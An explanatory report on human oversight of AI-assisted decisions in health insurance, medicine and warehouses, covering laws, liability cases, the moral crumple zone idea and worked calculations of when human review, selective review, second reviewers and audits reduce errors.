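California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional, not the software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

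SB 1120 is stricter than a rule that only requires a doctor's signature, because the doctor must also consider the individual patient. A doctor who refused a batch of claims without opening the files, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, would struggle to show that she had considered each patient. But the law sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many refusals one doctor may sign in a day, so enforcement would depend on inspectors obtaining records of how doctors worked.

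SB 1120 also leaves out many of the patients in the best-known disputes, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans that used naviHealth's predictions. Federal rules for those plans also require decisions to reflect the individual patient's circumstances and require a doctor or other suitable professional to review any refusal on medical grounds.

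In September 2026, California adopted a ban on firing workers by AI alone. The word "alone" is likely to raise the same question as "solely" in the GDPR. If a manager dismisses everyone the software recommends for dismissal, a court would have to decide whether she used her own judgement.

Several US states have laws that limit the pressure quotas put on warehouse workers. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of her quotas and bars quotas that prevent her from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. A worker who suspects that a quota has done this can request her own work-speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for not properly notifying workers at two warehouses of their quotas.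 Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed.

These laws protect workers' health but not the accuracy of their work. They would allow a quota that leaves time for breaks but not for checking whether two packets are stuck together. They also cover only warehouses, so they don't help a reviewer with a target of 180 refund decisions an hour.

### When a doctor relies on the system

English law has no special rule for medical errors that involve AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, published guidance on the subject in September 2026. It says that two older judgments still govern whether a clinician breached her duty, and that no case law has yet clarified how they apply to AI.

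Under the Bolam case of 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. Under the Bolitho case of 1997, a court can reject that opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis. Suppose software wrongly clears a scan and a radiologist agrees. Under Bolam, the court would ask whether responsible radiologists would have done the same with that scan and that output. If other radiologists defend her by saying that everyone now signs such results without reading them, the court could call the practice unreasonable under Bolitho.

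The same test could apply to a doctor who overrides a correct warning. Her legal risk may grow as software improves and more of her colleagues rely on it, because ignoring it could then fall outside accepted practice.

NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. Checking a mark on an image is much easier than checking a proposed diagnosis or a risk score. The guidance also lists likely areas of dispute, such as whether the clinician relied on the tool appropriately and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. A hospital that gives clinicians no time to check could therefore leave them in a weak position in a dispute.

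The clinician will not usually pay the damages. NHS Resolution considers patients far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer. Its schemes cover clinicians who use AI in their NHS work, even in ways their employer hasn't approved, but not their defence against criminal charges of gross negligence. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of a statement by a British legal expert group, adds that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care when they use AI, which means they remain responsible to the patient even if they hand part of the work to someone else.

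The trust may then try to recover the money from the developer, but whether it can depends on its contract. NHS Resolution advises organisations to make suppliers hold enough insurance, and warns that product liability law may not cover harm that takes years to appear. A cancer that software missed could be such a case. *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society called for new liability rules because it was concerned about this imbalance. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the matter.

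Blame can also arise outside claims for damages, such as at the inquest a coroner may hold when a patient dies. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), an article by another law firm, Weightmans, predicts that coroners will ask how much human oversight the hospital intended, how it trained its staff and whether anyone had raised concerns about the tool. They could question managers and digital teams as well as the doctor. To answer, the hospital needs to know which version of the software was running on the day. If the log is missing, the doctor's decision could be the only one that anyone can examine.

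In the United States, some patients have sued the companies instead. *When Medical AI Reaches the Court* (2026), an Arabic article from Asharq Al-Awsat, describes two lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI features in 2021. Both patients had a carotid artery injury and a stroke after surgery, and one alleges that the system showed the instruments in the wrong place. Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner says no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

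Such cases can reveal what an investigation of the surgeon alone would miss, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota partly granted a request for UnitedHealth's records on nH Predict, in the lawsuit described earlier. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the request covered how the software was used and overseen, and how employees were trained. The order did not decide whether the allegations were true.

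### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish drew on accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both emphasized the operators' mistakes. But the plant's controls had given its operators misleading information, and the aircraft's autopilot had disconnected suddenly while its speed readings were unreliable. The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber, but she had also been looking at her phone.

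A smaller case in London shows how this can happen in office work. According to the blog post *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, a healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to diabetic eye screening in 2025, although he didn't have diabetes. An AI tool had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable angina, added type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines, and given the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". An NHS representative called the episode "a one-off case of human error". The staff member who checked the summary had noticed problems, but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version.

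Someone did save the wrong file, but the same person had done the difficult part of the job by spotting the errors, and the software had produced the false diagnoses. Calling the episode human error directs attention to the worker's concentration. An investigator could equally ask why the tool invented an address, and why the screen let someone save the wrong version after correcting the draft.

People tend to blame the overseer partly because she is easy to identify. Sánchez contrasts a doctor's unaided decision, for which one licensed person is accountable, with an AI-supported decision, for which developers, deployers and users share accountability. An employer who wants a quick explanation will find the overseer's name on the record before finding the faulty code or the manager who set the workload.

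Overseers may also change how they work to avoid blame. EDPS notes that they may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to have been right. Suppose a wrong override brings a reviewer *b* times as much blame as a missed error. To minimise the blame she can expect, she should override only if the chance that the output is wrong is above *b*/(1 + *b*). The table applies this to the reviewer from the previous section, who has a d′ of 2 and works with a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

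| Blame for a wrong override, compared with a missed error | Errors she catches | Correct outputs she overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | 26% | 0.4% |
| The same | 46% | 1.8% |
| A third as much | 67% | 6.1% |

Heavier blame for missed errors would therefore make the reviewer catch more of them, but she would also make more unnecessary overrides. It would not make her better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Only the employer or the developer can change most of the things that would improve her judgment, such as the information on her screen or the time she has for each case.

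The law does not always let an organisation shift blame to its staff or software. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot, and an NHS trust is liable for its staff. These rules determine who compensates the victim, but they don't stop an employer from disciplining the overseer afterwards.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from various countries that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

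According to Green, the evidence suggests that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow wrong advice and override correct advice. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system. When critics ask whether the software is accurate or fair, officials reply that a human makes the final decision. The policy then gives false reassurance and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. Green would require agencies to show evidence that both the system and the planned oversight work before adopting them.

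The first step is stronger for some tasks than for others. It fits the mammogram experiments, where readers typically caught fewer than half of the system's errors. It is a weaker fit for the MASAI trial, where radiologists filtered out many false alarms, and for the New Zealand supermarkets, where staff seem to have rejected nearly all the false matches.

The second step is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether an organisation would have rejected a system if it had not been able to promise oversight. The same supermarkets offer some support for Green's view. The Privacy Commissioner's office relied on human checks because it doubted the software's fairness, so the checks helped make the system acceptable despite those doubts. They also stopped many wrong matches, so the reassurance had some basis in this case.

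Green studied public bodies, which owe citizens reasons for what they do. A shop or parcel company may need less justification to adopt software, so the promise of oversight may matter less to its decision.

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price list several others. A person can give reasons for a decision, treat those affected with dignity, slow down a process that moves too fast, or be accountable for the result. They argue that lawmakers should say which of these purposes a reviewer should serve, because a reviewer who suits one may be useless for another.

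A driver accused of fraud may prefer a human reviewer even if human reviewers make exactly as many mistakes as the software. He can tell the reviewer that the passenger gave the wrong address, ask what evidence she has, and appeal her decision to someone more senior. If nobody reviews his case, he may not even learn what he has to disprove.

This reply supports a right of appeal more than it supports having a person approve every case. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim gives the patient neither an accurate decision nor a hearing, while someone who examines only contested cases could spend an hour on each. A named reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Otherwise she becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", with her name on a decision she could not influence.

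Appeals offer limited protection because few refusals are appealed. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. The other 2.8 million refusals stood without an appeal. Many may have been correct, but some patients may have been too ill to appeal.

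## Which arrangements improve oversight, and when is it better to do without it?

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's is one of the better-tested protections against wrong advice, though it may make them less accurate when the advice is right. Having people review only the doubtful cases can leave fewer errors than having them review everything. If a system rarely makes errors and they are easy to correct, routine review can do more harm than good.

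### When a reviewer reduces errors

The earlier break-even calculation can be rewritten to give the error rate that patients or customers end up with. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer fixes a share *h* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

A reviewer who fixes 60% of a system's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs reduces an error rate of 5% to 3.9%, but raises an error rate of 1% to 2.4%. Review reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above *f* / (*h* + *f*), where *h* is the share of errors the reviewer fixes and *f* is the share of correct outputs she spoils. For this reviewer, the threshold is 3.2%.

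In the formula, *h* and *f* don't depend on the system's error rate, but people override less when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs were wrong, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 from the section on attention would catch only 10% of errors and wrongly change 0.05% of correct outputs. Reviewing every case would then reduce errors only from 1% to 0.95%.

The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. In 1,000 cases from the 1% system, the first reviewer fixes six errors and adds about 20. She still reduces total harm if each error she fixes would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as each one she adds.

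An arrangement can improve oversight by raising the share of errors the human reviewer fixes, lowering the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, or changing which cases she sees.

### Judging the case first

An overseer who writes down her own answer before seeing the system's can compare the two. In many public agencies, the official instead sees the system's assessment first and clicks to confirm or change it, without stating her own judgement.

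In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared showing people an AI system's assessment before they made a judgement with showing it afterwards. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the third. Across both experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw them before judging.

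A larger experiment also measured the effect of correct advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave 160 trainee teachers 12 classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of them wrong. With wrong advice, those who judged first had 91% higher odds of choosing the right plan for the right reason. With right advice, their odds were 18% lower, but the margin of error ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may not have lowered them.

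That possible loss matters at work, where most advice is right. Suppose people who see the advice first are correct in 50% of cases when it is wrong and 80% when it is right. By Yan's two estimates, judging first would change these figures to 66% and 77%. It would improve overall accuracy only if the system were wrong in more than about 18% of cases. If the loss was due to chance, judging first would help at any error rate.

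The best test with doctors, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear overall difference between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and doctors who judged first. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher, which could be chance. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher, which is harder to attribute to chance. The model alone scored about 90%, so it made few errors that judging first could have protected these doctors from.

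In the trial, doctors who judged a case before consulting the system pasted their answers into it along with the case. Transcripts suggested that the model relied on those answers, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. An employer who wants two independent opinions should keep the person's answer out of the system until both are complete.

Judging first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), though that difference could also be due to chance. Staff can limit the practice to some cases. At the hospital system studied by Ehsan and colleagues, one physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's radiotherapy plan before running the software, and the closest guess won a coffee.

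### Prompts that force a second look

A cognitive forcing function is a prompt that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer, such as a checklist, a pause, or a requirement that a doctor name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The most effective prompts were often those that people found frustrating or cumbersome.

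Such prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites research in which prompts made automation bias worse or led doctors to tire of alerts.

Warnings also have a mixed record. A warning display helped doctors in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial described earlier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with simpler messages. In two, the warnings reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations. In the third, people still followed wrong recommendations while using the AI, but were less likely to repeat its mistakes afterwards.

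Employers can also make corrections easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A screen that requires one click to approve a decision but a written reason to override it is therefore likely to discourage corrections. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in a pathology experiment that time pressure made people rely more on the system's advice, so adding prompts without reducing the caseload could be self-defeating.

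The less often a system errs, the more staff time a prompt takes for each additional error fixed. Suppose a prompt adds ten seconds to each of 1,000 cases, or 167 minutes in all, and raises the share of errors fixed from 40% to 60%. Each additional fix then takes 17 minutes of staff time if the system errs in 5% of cases, and 83 minutes if it errs in 1%. This is a good reason to prompt people only on cases that are likely to be wrong.

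### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A system can send a reviewer the cases it scores as uncertain, or an employer can choose the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 300 of those errors are among the 2,000 decisions it scores as least certain. The reviewer again fixes 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs.

| | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
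|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Review of all 10,000 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Review of the 2,000 doubtful cases | 180 | 34 | 354 |

Selective review leaves fewer errors than full review and takes a fifth of the work. The 8,000 decisions it skips have an error rate of 2.5%. This reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces only when the error rate is above 3.2%, so having her review those decisions would add errors overall.

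The MASAI trial is the best test of this in practice. It sorted mammograms by risk score, but it could not separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the images.

The weakness is the 200 errors in the decisions that nobody reviews. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), discussed in the previous section, warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. The system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it may continue unless its designers have built in a way to stop.

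### A second reviewer

Two people can judge a case separately, or the second can check the first's answer. Separate judgement keeps the first answer from influencing the second person, but both have to do the full work.

The rule for combining two reviewers' answers can matter more than having the second reviewer. The table assumes that both reviewers are like the one above and that their mistakes are unrelated.

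| Rule | Final error rate if the system errs in 5% of cases | If it errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| One reviewer | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Either reviewer can override | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Both must agree to override | 3.2% | 0.7% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before overriding the system makes review useful even for the more accurate system, with its 1% error rate, because two people rarely override the same correct output. The second review can also add little work. In 1,000 cases from that system, the first reviewer wants to override only about 26, and the second needs to see only those. The employer could mix in some ordinary cases so that the second reviewer doesn't know which ones the first rejected.

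However, requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding the system leaves more of its errors uncorrected, 64% compared with 40% for a single reviewer. A clinic that fears missed disease far more than unnecessary tests might therefore let either reviewer override. Two reviewers often make the same mistake, so the gain from requiring agreement would be smaller in practice than in the table.

The evidence for requiring a second person is indirect. The New Zealand supermarkets required two people to confirm a face match and seem to have stopped nearly all false matches, but no store tried a single checker for comparison. In the MASAI trial, software replaced the second radiologist for most women without an increase in interval cancers, so a second person is not always worth the cost.

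### Auditing samples and totals

An audit does not change past decisions, but it can lead to a better system. The evidence for audits comes from cases rather than trials. For example, the audit of the software that chose patients for extra care found a bias that reviewing referrals one at a time could not have shown. The audit led to a revised score that greatly reduced the bias.

The EDPS recommends that the sample cover different groups of people and include more high-risk and low-confidence cases. Its main objection to sampling is that review comes after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case.

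It also recommends auditing the overseers. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. An auditor can't tell whether this or any other agreement rate indicates a problem without knowing how often the recommendations were right.

### Showing who changed earlier decisions

Ehsan and colleagues also tried showing overseers each other's reasons. When specialists at the hospital system began to worry that they were accepting radiotherapy plans too readily, the researchers added a display to the planning software. It showed who had changed the plan in similar earlier cases, what they changed, when and why.

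The display could supply facts that the software lacked, for example that a patient from abroad may need a different treatment because of a visa. Specialists said the display helped them judge when to trust the software, and that seeing colleagues overrule the software reminded them to question their own quick approvals.

These benefits are self-reported. The researchers had no comparison group and did not report how many errors were caught. The display was in use by the sixth month. By the ninth, at least three of the staff who draft the plans said they had become slower at planning by hand, so the display may have improved their decisions without preserving that skill.

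A record of who overruled what could easily be used to monitor staff or to copy senior colleagues. The researchers kept the record from managers, separated it from performance data and let people hide their names. Without these protections, staff may give fewer honest reasons for overruling decisions.

### What these arrangements leave out

EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, which make a useful check on any plan. Two concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand over unusual cases. Seven concern how people and systems work together:

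- Automation doesn't influence human judgement.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.
- Overseers have the authority to decide.
- People and machines do better together.
- Overseers have working means to override.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight makes up for a system's faults.

The last three concern the overseers themselves, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

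Reviewers can address the machine's influence by judging each case before they see its answer, and they can use the reviewer formula to test whether people and machines do better together. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem.

The formula also shows why review can't make up for a poor system. A system that errs in 20% of cases has an error rate of 9.6% after review by the 60% reviewer, nearly twice that of an unreviewed system that errs in 5%.

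Prompts and displays don't give overseers the authority to overrule a system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups. Its advisers could overrule the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In those offices, having advisers make their own judgment before seeing the software's result would have changed little.

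Several other measures are only recommendations so far. EDPS suggests awareness checkpoints, short questions or simulated faults that bring an overseer's attention back to the system. The airport method of planting fake threats is the closest thing to a tested version. Mitchell and colleagues call for rotating overseers between tasks and training them to recognise their own fatigue, but they don't test either measure.

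### The case for removing routine review

Screening for diabetic eye disease is the clearest medical example of a system that works without a reviewer. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so patients need regular eye examinations. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes and gave results on the spot, without a specialist reading the images. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance for the US regulator.

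Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer 171 people, about half of them correctly, and miss 13 who have the disease. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a human already reviews the false alarms. Suppose she also read the images of the 829 people it cleared, and she too fixed 60% of errors and wrongly changed 2% of correct outputs. She would find eight more people with the disease, with more than 100 readings for each one found, and refer 16 people who don't have it.

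Having her read those images would improve detection. The argument against it is that her time may do more good elsewhere, especially if some patients would otherwise go unscreened or wait months for treatment.

Routine use gives a less complete record of the system's accuracy than the trial did, because a clinic normally follows up only the people it refers. The clinic soon learns about false alarms, but it may learn about missed disease only at the next screening or when a patient's sight gets worse. Few reported misses could mean either that the system is accurate or that missed cases haven't been found. The clinic can check by having a specialist read a random sample of the images that the software cleared.

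### The case for keeping it

A system's accuracy can drift when a clinic buys a new camera, the developer updates the software or different patients arrive. If its error rate rose from 1% to 4%, passing the 3.2% threshold, a reviewer who had been doing harm would start to help. But she might not notice the change, just as a nurse could not have noticed how poorly the first Epic Sepsis Model performed. A monthly audit of 200 random cases would find about eight errors instead of two, so drift is a stronger argument for audits than for reviewing every case.

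Rare, severe errors are a better reason to keep routine review. An employer may never have seen one in testing and so can't estimate the risk. If a single error could kill someone, it is reasonable to keep a reviewer even though she introduces minor errors of her own. Removing reviewers is also hard to reverse, because the people who could do the work lose practice or leave.

The right to appeal requires a person who can examine contested cases and change the result, but that person doesn't have to look at every case. Consent similarly requires human review only for those who want it. Some patients would give up a little accuracy to have a doctor read their scan, while others would rather have a machine's result the same day. A clinic can respect both preferences by telling patients that software reads the images and offering a human reading to anyone who wants one.

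### Choosing an arrangement

An employer can choose in four steps:

1. Measure how often the system errs on cases with known answers, separately for each type of case. If nobody can establish the right answers, don't automate decisions that could do serious harm.
2. Measure how many errors the reviewers fix and how many correct outputs they spoil, at normal working speed. Seeded errors make this possible when real ones are rare.
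3. For each type of case, weigh the harm that review prevents against the harm it causes, including its cost. Review every case if it helps for all types, and only some if it helps for some. If it helps for none, rely on audits and appeals.
4. Compare the result with people working without the system. If they would do less harm, don't automate the decision.

In a hypothetical example, hospital software decides whether a chest X-ray is normal, and warehouse software decides which bay a parcel goes to. Reviewers in both places correct 60% of the software's errors and change 2% of its correct outputs to wrong ones.

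| Type of case | Cases | System's errors | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays the software is unsure about | 4,000 | 320 | 192 | 74 |
| X-rays it confidently calls normal | 6,000 | 30 | 18 | 119 |
| Parcels with batteries | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 18 |
| Other parcels | 49,000 | 150 | 90 | 977 |

The hospital should review the uncertain X-rays. Reviewing the others would find disease in 18 more patients but also send 119 healthy ones for unnecessary tests. That is worthwhile if missing a disease does more than 6.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, which is likely when the disease could be a tumour or a collapsed lung. In that case, the hospital should review every X-ray, provided that this gives better results than radiologists working without the software.

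In the warehouse, checking the 49,000 parcels without declared batteries at ten seconds each would take 136 hours and send far more parcels to the wrong bay than it corrected. The company should audit a sample of them and redeliver any parcels that go astray. Parcels with declared batteries are different, because one in the wrong bay could end up on an aircraft and catch fire. Checking all 1,000 would take less than three hours. The audit should also look for batteries that the sender didn't declare, because the system would never send those parcels to a reviewer.
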